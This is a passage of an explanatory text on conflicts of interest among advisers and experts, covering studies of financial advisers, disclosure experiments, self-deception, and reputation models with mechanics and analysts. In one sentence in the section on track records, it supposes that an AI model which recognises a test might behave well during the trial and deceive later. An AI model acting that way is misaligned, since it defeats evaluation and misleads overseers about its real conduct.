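Even the researchers who audited the Boston advisers couldn't be sure of the advisers' motives from the recommendations alone, because some advisers may sincerely believe that skilled managers beat the market and that recent winners will keep winning. The table compares what three kinds of adviser would probably do with the auditors' portfolios.

| The client's portfolio | Aligned adviser with sound beliefs | Biased adviser who wants fees | Aligned adviser who believes in active funds |
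|---|---|---|---|
| Funds that recently did well | Advises against chasing returns | Encourages it | Encourages it |
| A lot of company stock | Suggests diversifying | Suggests selling it to buy active funds | Suggests selling it to buy active funds |
| Cheap index funds | Leaves them alone | Suggests active funds | Suggests active funds |

An adviser who recommends expensive funds for the fees and one who believes in them can give a client the same advice. One way to tell them apart is to compare what they do for themselves with what they do for clients, as Levitt and Syverson did with estate agents who sold their own homes. An adviser who recommends expensive funds only for the fees should privately own cheap ones.

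*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) found that advisers in a large Canadian sample typically invested their own money as they advised their clients to. They traded often, chased returns, preferred expensive active funds and didn't diversify enough. Their net return was −3 percent a year, about the same as their clients'. CXO Advisory's *Ask for Advisor's Personal Investing Performance?*, which summarises a 2017 version of the study, gives the sample as 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients of two large dealers from 1999 to 2013. Before fees, and allowing for risk, the advisers did slightly worse than their clients.

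Most of the advisers seem to have believed their own advice. They might have bought bad funds so they could tell clients, "I own this one myself," but they continued to hold expensive portfolios after they left the industry and had no clients to persuade.

In *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), an earlier version of the study, Linnainmaa and colleagues reported that conflicts of interest sometimes led advisers to make trades that served only themselves, but they attributed most of the variation in advisers' earnings to differences in beliefs. Commissions may also influence which beliefs are common in the profession. A firm that earns its money from active funds has reason to hire people who believe in them and to train its staff to share that belief, and it can do this without asking anyone to lie.

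The remedy for poor advice depends on its cause. If an adviser recommends an expensive fund for the commission, removing the commission may be enough. An adviser who sincerely believes in the fund would keep recommending it, so a client could verify that the adviser's interests matched their own and still get poor advice. The client wouldn't detect the problem by looking at the adviser's own portfolio either.

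### Advisers who deceive themselves

An incentive can cause an adviser to be honestly mistaken, not only to give advice they know is bad. Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020), in *Bribing the Self*, tested this in experiments where advisers recommended one of several investments and earned more for recommending a particular one. Some advisers learned about the incentive before evaluating the options, while others learned about it after evaluating them privately but before making a recommendation. The experiments had more than 2,000 participants, according to RIA Intel's *Advisor ethics can resemble a house of mirrors*.

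Advisers who learned about the incentive first were more likely to give biased advice. If all the bias came from deliberate lying, the order shouldn't have mattered, because an adviser willing to lie for money could do so in either order.

Suppose fund A has the higher expected return, fund B is safer, and A pays the adviser a bonus. An adviser who knows about the bonus from the start can decide that return matters most, and then recommend A with a clear conscience. An adviser who learns about the bonus after concluding that B is better can't do this so easily, because recommending A would mean going against a judgement they remember making. Consistent with this explanation, Gneezy and colleagues found that learning about the incentive before evaluating the investments changed advisers' own beliefs about them and which they preferred.

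Advisers still favored the investment that paid them more when they had only a minimal justification for it, but not when they had none. The Indian insurance agents, however, recommended policies that were worse for any customer. Perhaps many of them didn't understand the policies, or perhaps people who sell on commission for a living are more willing to lie than people in an experiment.

Self-deception makes it less useful to question the adviser. An adviser who has convinced themselves that fund A is better can sincerely tell a client that the commission made no difference. The experiment also suggests having experts record their assessment before they learn what each option pays, as a precaution. This is practical for a hospital committee choosing between suppliers, but much less so for an adviser who has known the commission rates for years.

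### Why behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants

A client cannot work out an adviser's motive from behaviour alone, however long they watch. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer needs further assumptions even if they know what someone would do in every possible situation. Their paper is about computer programs that try to learn what people want from what people do, but the argument applies to any observer.

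Armstrong and Mindermann split every explanation of a person's behaviour into two parts. The reward function scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. The planner is whatever turns those wants into actions, including skill, false beliefs and bad habits. An explanation fits if the planner, given the reward function, produces the observed behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner fits, because one can always choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour and does not depend on the reward function.

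Take an adviser who always recommends the fund with the higher commission. All of the following explanations fit perfectly.

| What the adviser wants | How the adviser pursues it |
|---|---|
| High commissions | Competently |
| The client's benefit | By mistaking a high commission for a sign of quality |
| Low commissions | By always choosing the worst option for this goal |
| Nothing in particular | Not at all: recommending the higher-commission fund is a fixed habit |

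When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. By this measure, the explanation that the adviser wants low commissions and always fails is about as simple as the explanation that the adviser wants high commissions and succeeds. Reversing both the goal and the way of pursuing it takes very little extra code, like adding two minus signs. The fixed habit is close to the simplest possible explanation, because any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and this one contains almost nothing else.

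A realistic description of a person, with particular goals and weaknesses, needs a longer program. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim informally but don't prove it. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, because somebody could design a language in which a favoured explanation is short.

Nobody would seriously believe that an adviser who keeps earning high commissions wants low ones and fails every time. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge one another's motives all the time and often agree. They argue that people must be relying on shared "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and how sensibly they pursue it. No amount of observation can supply these assumptions.

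The simplest such assumption is that people choose whatever best serves their goals. Economists who infer preferences from purchases usually assume this, and under it the adviser in the table wants high commissions. A weaker version allows for random mistakes, which become rarer as more is at stake. For an adviser choosing between funds A and B, it can take the form

log(chance of "A" / chance of "B") = c × (extra commission on A) + k × (extra benefit of A to the client),

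where c and k measure how much the adviser cares about each. Suppose the adviser recommends A 88 percent of the time when A pays 100 dollars more in commission and the funds are equally good. Suppose the figure is also 88 percent when the commissions are equal and A is worth 200 dollars more to the client. The logarithm is about 2 in both cases, so c is 0.02 and k is 0.01. This adviser cares twice as much about a dollar of commission as about a dollar for the client.

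But that conclusion holds only if the adviser judges the funds correctly on average. If the adviser always underestimates the benefit to clients by half, the 200 dollars looks like 100, and an adviser who cares equally about both would make the same recommendations. More observations don't remove this kind of error, because only random mistakes average out. To measure the bias, the client would have to know the size of the adviser's error.

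Looking at how someone reaches a decision can help reveal their motives. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards would beat. Bob has been betting as if he holds that pair, and Alice calls, matching his bet instead of folding. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be calling because his confidence suggests that he has the cards. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to make the same move. Someone who could see her reasoning might find out whether she was calculating odds or studying Bob, provided they interpreted it correctly.

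Experimenters who vary an incentive at random can rely on weaker assumptions. Lu didn't need to know how well the Chinese doctors prescribed, because good and bad doctors were equally likely to face either incentive. The comparison shows that the prospect of a share raised the cost of prescriptions for insured patients, but not whether the doctors knew they were overprescribing or, like the advisers in *Bribing the Self*, had persuaded themselves that the patients needed the more expensive drugs.

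## Does it help to make experts disclose their conflicts of interest?

Because clients can rarely detect a hidden incentive, regulators often require experts to disclose it. Under the American Medical Association's code of ethics, doctors must tell patients if they partly own the facility they are referring them to. The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires companies to publish what they pay their auditors for non-audit work. A "Sponsored" label in a chatbot also discloses a conflict of interest. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, observe that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest include disclosure, and that some include only disclosure.

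Disclosure could help because clients who know an adviser earns more on fund A can give less weight to a recommendation of A. When half of the advisers in the fund example were biased, learning the adviser's motive raised the client's average payoff from 0.775 to 0.850. Advisers who expect clients to give their advice less weight also have a reason to turn down the commission. But the example assumed that advisers give the same advice whether or not clients know their motives. If disclosure changes the advice, clients may gain less, or even lose.

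### When clients have only the adviser's word

Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, compared cheap talk in which the expert must reveal their bias with cheap talk in which the client can learn of it only from the advice. They found that in many cases both the expert and the client do better if the bias stays hidden.

This can happen to the client who must decide what share of their savings to put into stocks. Suppose the adviser is equally likely to want the client to invest 10 points more than is best or 10 points less. If an adviser who wants the client to invest more has to disclose this, they can credibly say only "low" or "high", because the client would adjust any exact figure downward. The client's typical error is then 18 points.

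If the direction stays hidden, the two possibilities cancel out, as in the exception Ottaviani considered. A client who hears "60 percent" does best to invest 60 percent, so the adviser has no reason to exaggerate. The client's typical error in this case is about 9 points.

| Size of the bias | Typical error, direction disclosed | Typical error, direction hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6 points | 1 point |
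| 5 points | 13 points | 5 points |
| 10 points | 18 points | 9 points |
| 20 points | 25 points | 17 points |
| 25 points | 29 points | 20 points |

An adviser with a bias of 25 points can tell the client something useful only if the direction of that bias stays hidden. This example depends on upward and downward biases being equally common, but Li and Madarász find that hiding the bias lets the more biased experts communicate more precisely in other cases too.

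Disclosure has the opposite effect in Chung and Harbaugh's game, where neutral salespeople can stop pushing product B once customers know that the salespeople earn the same on both products.

### When the expert can show evidence

If clients know that every adviser wants to sell, they treat silence as bad news, so advisers with verifiable evidence show all but the worst of it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling. Suppose a fund's independent rating is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and the adviser knows the rating. If advisers hid all ratings below 50, clients would assume that a hidden rating was about 25, so an adviser whose fund was rated 40 would do better to show the rating.

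Real audiences aren't always suspicious enough for this to work. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, mention research on films that studios release without showing them to critics. These films earn more than films with bad reviews, because some people don't take the missing reviews as a sign that the film is bad.

Onuchic shows that hidden motives can stop the unravelling even if clients are perfectly rational. Suppose half of the advisers gain when a client buys the fund and half lose, perhaps because they earn more on a rival product. Advisers who gain show only ratings above 50, and advisers who lose show only ratings below 50, so half of all ratings stay hidden. When an adviser shows nothing, the client can't tell whether the hidden rating is good or bad and assumes 50. An adviser who wants the sale and has a rating of 40 therefore does better to keep quiet.

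If these advisers had to reveal whether they gain or lose from the sale, unravelling would start again and clients would see every rating. This benefit arises only when some advisers gain and others lose. If all advisers gain but by different amounts, clients already take silence as a sign of a bad rating.

Onuchic finds a less favourable result when sellers commit in advance to a policy on which evidence they will show. This commitment can represent a long relationship in which a broker sticks to a policy because clients would otherwise stop believing the broker's reports.

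Suppose some of a broker's funds pay a commission of 10 dollars and the others pay 2 dollars, and clients can't tell which is which. Each fund is equally likely to be good or bad, and the broker has a report showing its quality. The broker's best policy is to show the good reports on 10-dollar funds and the bad reports on 2-dollar funds, and to hide the rest. A missing report then means either a bad 10-dollar fund or a good 2-dollar fund, so clients treat it as neutral. The policy shifts sales from the 2-dollar funds to the 10-dollar funds. Onuchic calls this motive the steering incentive. Steering works only if the broker shows clients some evidence.

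Now suppose the law makes the broker reveal each fund's commission. A client who sees a 10-dollar commission and no report will conclude that the fund is poor, so steering no longer works. The broker must either show all the reports on a fund or show none. The table gives the broker's average commission per client if 20 percent of clients buy after a bad report and 80 percent buy after a good one.

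| Clients who buy when they have no news either way | Broker shows every report | Broker shows none | Broker steers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (concave demand) | $3.00 | $3.60 | $3.90 |
| 50% (linear demand) | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.60 |
| 40% (convex demand) | $3.00 | $2.40 | $3.30 |

When commissions are hidden, the broker earns most by steering, whatever the shape of demand, and clients see half of the reports. When commissions are visible, the effect depends on the shape of demand. With concave demand, the broker loses more customers from a bad report than it gains from a good one, so it shows no reports and clients are less well informed than when commissions were hidden. With convex demand, the reverse is true, so the broker shows every report. With linear demand, the broker earns the same either way.

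Demand is likely to be concave when clients have poor alternatives and will buy anything that seems adequate, and convex when they have good alternatives and buy only what looks excellent. Onuchic cites a model in which demand becomes more convex as more firms compete, so revealing motives may inform clients better in competitive markets.

Transparency can also discourage research. In the linear case, the reports earn the broker an extra 60 cents per client when the commissions are hidden and nothing extra when they are visible. A broker who has to pay for the reports would therefore stop buying them once clients can see the commissions. Onuchic finds that, with linear demand, more transparency always leads sellers to obtain less precise information, even if they can't commit to a policy.

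Li and Liu (2022), in *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest*, consider experts who may have no evidence. If clients know that an adviser wants them to invest more, they will suspect that a silent adviser is hiding bad news. When the adviser has no evidence, this suspicion leads clients to invest too little. Clients who don't know which way the adviser leans interpret silence more neutrally. Li and Liu conclude that disclosing the bias hurts clients when the bias is small and experts are seldom informed, but helps them otherwise.

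The models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about what experts can say and know. Hiding a motive can make an unverifiable claim more believable. It can also protect experts who report nothing, whether they have no evidence or are withholding it. All these models assume that clients draw the correct conclusion from a disclosure, but experiments suggest that many people don't.

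### How people react to a disclosure

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which people estimated the value of a jar of coins and earned more if they were accurate. An adviser with better information about the jar gave each person a suggestion. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. Only some of the advisers with this conflict of interest had to disclose it. Advisers exaggerated more when they had disclosed the conflict, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for this. Disclosure therefore raised the advisers' earnings and lowered the estimators'.

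Sah and Loewenstein found the same pattern with 97 pairs of people in Pittsburgh. The adviser knew that a grid of 900 positions contained 409 filled dots, while the client saw only nine of the positions. The client earned $5 for estimating the number of filled dots to within 10. The adviser earned $5 if the estimate was too high, and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high.

| Average result | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
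|---|---|---|
| Advice above the true number | 29 dots | 92 dots |
| Client's estimate above the true number | 14 dots | 100 dots |
| Clients within 10 dots of the truth | 27% | 13% |
| Client's earnings | $1.37 | $0.65 |
| Adviser's earnings | $3.53 | $6.09 |

Clients who learned of the conflict said they trusted the advice less, yet their average estimate was slightly higher than the average advice. The difference in clients' earnings could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the differences in advice and estimates are much clearer.

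Advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure because they expect clients to discount what they say. They may also feel that misleading a client is fairer once the client has been warned, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. Loewenstein and colleagues report stronger support for moral licensing. In one follow-up study, people judged biased advice less unethical when it followed a disclosure. In another, many advisers exaggerated more after disclosure, but a smaller group held back because they thought clients would see through an extreme figure.

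Clients often discount advice too little because it is hard to ignore a number after hearing it. In a dissertation that includes the coin-jar study, Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States. The students first saw a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some also read that the suggestion came from somebody trying to make them answer too high, or too low. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

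People who read a disclosure also rarely learn how large the bias is. A client who learns that an adviser earns a commission still has to guess how much that adviser exaggerates because of it.

Disclosure's effect on advisers is better established than its effect on clients. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) repeated the test with estimates of house prices. Sah ran a direct replication in 2019 and again found that advisers gave more biased advice after disclosure. Like the original study, the replication found little or no evidence that disclosure changed the size or accuracy of clients' estimates.

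### The pressure to say yes

A client can fully understand a disclosure and still follow bad advice. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, recruited 240 people in Pittsburgh and paired advisers with strangers, who chose between two lotteries whose prizes depended on the roll of a die. People in an earlier test would have paid an average of about $30 for all the prizes in lottery A and $11 for those in lottery B. Choosers could see both lists of prizes, so they didn't need an expert to tell them that A was better.

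Some advisers could roll a die for a prize of their own only if the chooser picked B. Most of them recommended B, whether or not they had to disclose this incentive. When they kept it hidden, 53 percent of the choosers who were advised to pick B did so. When the advisers wrote that they would get a prize only if the chooser picked B, 81 percent followed the advice.

Choosers who received the disclosure trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser. A disclosure can sound like a request for a favour. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that in medicine it can also make refusal seem like an accusation. A patient might decline to join a drug trial because they prefer their present treatment, but if the doctor has just mentioned being paid for each recruit, the patient may worry that refusing will imply that the doctor is corrupt.

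In the lottery experiment, the choosers met the adviser and made their choice while the adviser watched. Clients who read a disclosure at home would probably feel much less pressure.

### When disclosure improves the advice

Disclosure helped when Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, an option that advisers in the coin-jar and dot experiments didn't have. Sah and Loewenstein's advisers could choose to earn $5 if the client's estimate was accurate or $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. When they knew that the client wouldn't learn about their choice, 63 percent chose the conflict, compared with 33 percent when they had to disclose it. With disclosure, the share of clients with accurate estimates rose from 14 to 35 percent, and clients' average earnings rose from $0.71 to $1.73.

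Sah and Loewenstein repeated this with university alumni as advisers. When the conflict would stay hidden, 39 percent accepted it, compared with 16 percent when they had to disclose it. When disclosure was voluntary, 24 percent accepted the conflict, and every adviser who refused it chose to tell the client so. Disclosure can therefore protect clients who don't know how to discount advice, if advisers know about the requirement before they decide whether to accept the conflict.

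The effect of disclosure also depends on professional norms. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure made people playing the role of adviser more biased in financial settings, where they thought self-interest was normal, but less biased in medical settings, where they thought the client should come first. It also typically reduced bias among professional financial and medical advisers. The advisers in the coin-jar and dot studies weren't professionals advising their own clients, so those studies may exaggerate how much disclosure harms real professionals' advice.

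Other experimenters have found that disclosure works better when clients get feedback or can punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. In one, by Koch and Schmidt, advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, so feedback often exposed an adviser whose advice fell outside it. In another, by Church and Kuang, an adviser who gave bad advice was certain to pay a penalty if the client asked for one. Cain and Banker make a similar criticism of some of Sah's designs, in which the medical advisers knew that one option was clearly worse for the client.

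Cain helped run the coin-jar experiment, so he is defending his own work. But the objection fits what Gneezy and colleagues found about advisers who come to believe their own biased advice. A doctor who sincerely thinks a sponsor's drug is best has no lie to hide, so fear of exposure won't make that doctor more careful.

### Payments from drug companies

Many American doctors receive money from the companies whose drugs and devices they use. In *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when patients learn about these payments. They studied 1,903 patients of a large academic hospital whose doctors had each earned more than 20,000 dollars from industry in the previous year. The researchers randomly selected which patients would receive appointment reminders that mentioned the payments.

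Patients who received the disclosure knew more about their doctors' payments, but they trusted their doctors and the hospital as much as other patients did. They were also no more likely to miss or cancel appointments. Adding an explanation of the risks or benefits of such payments made no significant difference. The trust results come from the 68 percent of eligible patients who answered a survey, all of whom had kept their appointments.

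The patients may have had good reasons not to react. They couldn't tell from a letter about a payment which of the doctor's recommendations to doubt, and finding a new doctor takes time. They may also have thought the payments were harmless. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 90 percent of patients had little or no worry about researchers' financial ties to drug companies.

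Public reporting might still influence doctors, even if patients ignore it. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021) summarises several studies of American disclosure laws. After Massachusetts passed such a law, doctors prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. Prescriptions fell for both branded and generic versions, so doctors weren't just switching to cheaper generics. This could mean less overtreatment, but it could also mean that some patients went without drugs they needed.

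The federal law, often called the Sunshine Act, had little effect on the average payment, but companies began to pay larger sums to fewer doctors. Another study found that in states that required companies' payments to be made public, payments fell for doctors who accepted less than 100 dollars and rose for those who accepted more.

The fall in small payments fits what Sah and Loewenstein expected, since they thought most doctors would decide that free pens and calendars weren't worth the trouble of disclosing. But they also argued that a free holiday would be more tempting and correspondingly more damaging to disclose. The rise in large payments suggests that this damage is too small to deter doctors who are offered a lot. Perhaps doctors will accept a public record in return for a large consulting fee but not for a free lunch, especially if patients don't mind.

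Sah and Loewenstein also mention Washington, D.C., where drug companies had to report their marketing costs. The companies' spending on marketing, including gifts to doctors, fell between 2007 and 2010. Sah and Loewenstein couldn't tell whether the change came from the doctors or the companies. A recession during those years may explain part of the fall.

### Better ways to disclose

The pressure to follow bad advice is easier to remove than the bias itself. Sah and colleagues found that clients felt less pressure when they learned of the conflict from someone other than the adviser, or when the adviser didn't know they were aware of it. Letting clients decide in private or change their minds later also helped. Loewenstein and colleagues therefore suggest giving patients time at home to decide on matters such as joining a clinical trial.

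The letters that Rose and colleagues tested already had some of these advantages, since patients could read them before seeing the doctor. The letters informed patients but did not change their trust, so removing the pressure may not be enough if patients have no other advice to compare with the doctor's.

Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, found that disclosure helped laypeople when they could also consult an unbiased adviser. But people were poor judges of whether they needed one. Disclosure could also hurt people whose adviser had a conflict but gave good advice, because it made them less willing to follow the advice.

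Access to an unbiased adviser may not be enough. In an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people gave proper weight to two conflicting opinions only if they received both at the same time and knew which adviser had a conflict of interest. The biased advice also had to be clearly biased. Patients who hear a plausible recommendation from their doctor and get a second opinion weeks later don't meet these conditions.

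## Can a record of good advice show that the motive is good?

A client who can't see an adviser's commissions can still remember how earlier recommendations turned out. Five good recommendations may be a reason to trust the sixth, depending on what a biased adviser would have recommended in those five cases.

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel studied an expert who may secretly want the opposite of what is best for the decision maker. Such an expert gains little by lying straight away, because a decision maker who catches the lie will stop listening. The expert does better by giving good advice while little is at stake and waiting to lie until there is a lot to gain.

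Suppose an adviser earns $500 a year in fees from a client and expects to keep the client for ten more years. If the client would discover a bad recommendation and leave, making one would cost the adviser about $5,000. Even a thoroughly biased adviser won't make a bad recommendation for an extra commission of $300. Then the client retires and asks where to put a pension of $200,000. If the worse fund now pays an extra $8,000, the biased adviser will recommend it and accept losing the client.

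Sobel's theory also explains why people enter long relationships without a binding contract. As long as the expert would gain more from future business than from any single lie, the decision maker gets good advice from both kinds of expert. That protection weakens when the expert is about to retire or the decision maker is about to leave.

### What five honest reports prove

Let the client start with an 80 percent chance that the adviser is aligned, and let h be the chance that a biased adviser would have given honest advice on each occasion. By Bayes' rule, after n honest reports,

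chance that the adviser is aligned = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × hⁿ).

| Honest reports so far | Biased adviser honest half the time | Biased adviser honest nine times in ten | Biased adviser always honest at these stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 89% | 82% | 80% |
| 5 | 99% | 87% | 80% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 97% | 80% |

The last column describes the retiring client's situation. Every earlier temptation was too small to make a biased adviser lie, so the good advice was not evidence of a good motive. The chance that the adviser will lie about the pension is still 20 percent, although a client who used the first column would estimate it at below 1 percent.

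A record of good advice is evidence of a good motive only where a biased expert would have advised differently from one who shares the client's interests. An adviser who once told a client to keep a cheap index fund, and gave up a 6,000-dollar commission by doing so, has given better evidence of a good motive than one who gave sound advice on fifty small matters. But a client who doesn't know the commissions can't tell which recommendations cost the adviser money, and so can't tell which ones are evidence of motive.

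### Letting biased experts reveal themselves

The more effectively reputation keeps biased experts honest, the less clients learn about who is biased. Pavesi and Scotti (2019) studied this trade-off in *Good Lies*, where an adviser's ability and integrity are both uncertain. If every adviser tells the truth, the client can judge ability by how often the advice is right. But biased and unbiased advisers of equal ability are then right equally often, so the client learns nothing about integrity.

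Suppose 80 of 100 advisers are aligned, 20 are biased, and all of them can identify the better of two funds three times in four. Clients keep only the advisers whose first recommendation proves right. If every adviser is honest, 60 aligned and 15 biased advisers remain, so the aligned share is still 80 percent. If the biased advisers always recommend fund A, they are right only half the time, so only 10 of them remain and the aligned share rises to 86 percent.

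The drawback is that the client gets some bad advice in the first round. Pavesi and Scotti conclude that this tradeoff can be worthwhile for a client whose later decisions matter much more than the present one, but only if biased experts lie sufficiently more than unbiased ones. When only the unbiased experts lie, to look unbiased, the client never ends up with better advisers than if all experts were honest.

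This suggests trying out a new adviser on small decisions where the adviser could gain by lying. But an adviser who expects a large decision to follow has a reason to behave well during the trial, and an AI model that recognises a test might too.

### When honest advice looks biased

A concern for reputation can improve the advice of biased experts, but it can also make aligned experts lie. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) gives the example of a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. Racists also oppose affirmative action, so a policy maker who hears the social scientist advise against it will think the social scientist more likely to be racist and will discount later advice on other subjects. The social scientist may therefore recommend affirmative action, purely so that the policy maker will trust that later advice.

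The same thing can happen with the two funds. As before, 80 advisers are aligned and right three times in four, and 20 are biased and always recommend A. When A is the better fund, 60 aligned and 20 biased advisers recommend it, so the chance that an adviser who correctly recommends A is aligned drops from 80 percent to 75 percent. If the recommendation of A is wrong, the chance drops to 50 percent. An adviser who recommends B is certain to be aligned, even if B turns out to be the worse fund, because biased advisers never recommend it.

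An aligned adviser who believes that A is better must therefore choose between helping the client now and being believed later. In Morris's model, the client puts a larger share of the money into A when A is more likely to be better. By Morris's formulas, the aligned adviser in this example would falsely say "B" only if the later decision mattered at least about 34 times as much as the present one. If the client thought that only half of all advisers were aligned, 12 times would be enough. So the risk that an aligned adviser gives false advice is small when the two decisions are similarly important, and greater when the adviser answers a minor question early in a long career with a suspicious audience.

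Once aligned advisers start to lie, clients learn that "B" often comes from advisers who believe in A, so they react to it less. A false "B" then does less harm, which makes lying easier for aligned advisers to justify. Saying "A" also becomes more suspicious, so biased advisers gain less from it. Morris proves that if the later decision is important enough, the advice on the first one conveys no information.

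Morris identifies three effects of letting clients remember an adviser's past. Biased advisers behave better and clients learn something about who is biased, but aligned advisers may hold back the truth to avoid looking biased. Which effect is largest depends on the case. Aligned advisers hold back only if clients suspect a bias in one particular direction. In Sobel's model, an adviser who works against the client lies in both directions, so neither recommendation looks worse than the other and an aligned adviser can safely be honest. Aligned advisers also have no reason to hold back if they can later prove what their research showed. Pavesi and Scotti add that when clients are unsure of an adviser's ability as well as their bias, a strong concern for reputation no longer destroys all communication, because being right counts in the adviser's favour.

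### The mechanic who avoids replacing engines

Reputation can do more damage when clients are free to stay away. In the model in *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003), the expert's concern to look good destroys the whole value of the service. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2002) explain the argument in *When is Reputation Bad?* with a mechanic who sees whether each car needs a new engine or only a tune-up, which are equally likely. An honest mechanic wants what is best for the customer, while a bad one replaces every engine. Each customer comes once and knows which repairs earlier customers received, but not whether they needed them.

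Suppose the right repair is worth 100 dollars to the customer and the wrong one costs 250. A bad mechanic replaces every engine, which is the right repair half the time, so the customer loses 75 dollars on average. An honest mechanic replaces only the half that need it. Customers will therefore visit only if they see at least a 43 percent chance that the mechanic is honest. If they start at 80 percent, a first new engine lowers the figure to 67 percent, a second to 50 and a third to 33, so customers stop coming after three new engines in a row.

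Suppose an honest mechanic has replaced two engines, both of which needed replacing, and the third customer also needs a new engine. Replacing it would end the business. A tune-up would be the wrong repair, but it would prove that the mechanic isn't the bad type, because a bad mechanic never does one. A mechanic who cares enough about future customers will therefore do the tune-up. The third customer can foresee this and stays away, because a mechanic who does a tune-up whatever the car needs is no better than one who always replaces the engine.

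This means two engine replacements are enough to drive customers away. An honest mechanic will therefore avoid making the second replacement, so the second customer stays away as well. By the same reasoning, so does the first, and the mechanic gets no business despite being honest and wanting to help.

Real garages have customers, so some of the assumptions must fail in practice. Ely and Välimäki show that the loss can be avoided if all the parties take a long view. A regular customer, or a company with a fleet of cars, can risk one bad repair to learn about the mechanic and benefit from the knowledge later. A single motorist would take the same risk, but other people would benefit. Ely and colleagues find that the result also fails if customers think the mechanic is likely enough to be honest whatever the consequences. The result also requires that staying away hides the mechanic's conduct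 from later customers, and that every service customers want sometimes looks like the work of a bad mechanic.

### Experts who want to look competent

Some experts have no stake in either fund and only want clients to think them well informed. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, show that even these experts usually have a reason not to report what they find, although they gain by being right.

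An analyst's research may point to fund B when everyone believes fund A has an 80 percent chance of being better. If the research is right 70 percent of the time, the analyst should still think A has a 63 percent chance of being better. An analyst who wants to look accurate therefore says "A", just like one whose research pointed to A, so the client learns nothing from either. In this example, analysts report their findings honestly only when the common view puts A's chances between 30 and 70 percent.

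A good record can thus mislead clients about competence as well as motive. In cases like this, analysts who repeated the common view would be right 80 percent of the time, compared with only 70 percent for those who reported their own research, although the latter's reports would contain the information the client lacks.

When more than two findings are possible, the experts in Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory typically shade their reports toward what people expect, because an extreme forecast makes them look poorly informed. In *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2002), the expert can credibly convey which way the evidence points but not how strongly. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the theory in a laboratory in *Looking into Crystal Balls*. As predicted, people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, though they also behaved in ways that the standard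 theory doesn't predict.

Experts who want to look competent are also reluctant to admit ignorance. Backus and Little (2018), in *I Don't Know*, quote the basketball executive Daryl Morey on his interview with the consulting firm McKinsey. The interviewers told him he wasn't certain enough in his opinions, and he replied that this was because he wasn't certain.

In Backus and Little's model, a good expert knows whether a question is answerable by an expert and, if it is, knows the answer. A bad expert knows neither. Suppose half of the experts are good and half of the questions are answerable, with two equally likely answers. If all experts without an answer said so, a third of them would be good experts facing an impossible question, so the client would think an expert who admitted ignorance had a one-third chance of being good. A correct guess would raise that chance to 100 percent, while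 a wrong one would leave it at one third, because good and bad experts without an answer have the same reason to guess. Guessing can only help, so these experts won't admit ignorance even if the client can check whether answers were right.

Backus and Little suggest checking whether the question was answerable. If the client does this, a good expert who knows that the data can't settle a question has a strong reason to say so, since any answer would make them look like a bad expert. Bad experts can't be sure which questions are safe to answer. With the numbers above, they admit ignorance half the time and guess the other half, while good experts always admit it. The client needs someone who can judge whether a question is answerable, so Backus and Little favour having experts manage other experts.

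### Does the prospect of repeat business help?

Schneider (2012), in *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services*, tested whether mechanics behave better toward customers who might return. Undercover researchers took a test car to real garages under matched conditions, posing sometimes as one-time customers and sometimes as potential repeat customers. Garages often did unnecessary work and often missed work the car needed. The prospect of repeat business didn't significantly improve the results.

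The experiment could have missed a small benefit. But the result makes sense for a credence good like car repair, because customers who never learn that work was unnecessary have no reason to go elsewhere. A mechanic who simply overlooked a fault wouldn't have found it for a loyal customer either.

Garages respond to a different incentive when the result is easy to see. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, a study of vehicle emission inspections in California, found that drivers were 30 percent more likely to return to a firm where their car had passed than to one where it had failed. Demand also depended on how often a firm failed other people's cars. These customers can reward an inspector who doesn't invent faults, but they may also reward one who overlooks real ones. Inspectors who want repeat business therefore have a reason to please the driver, even when passing the car would harm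 the people who breathe its exhaust.

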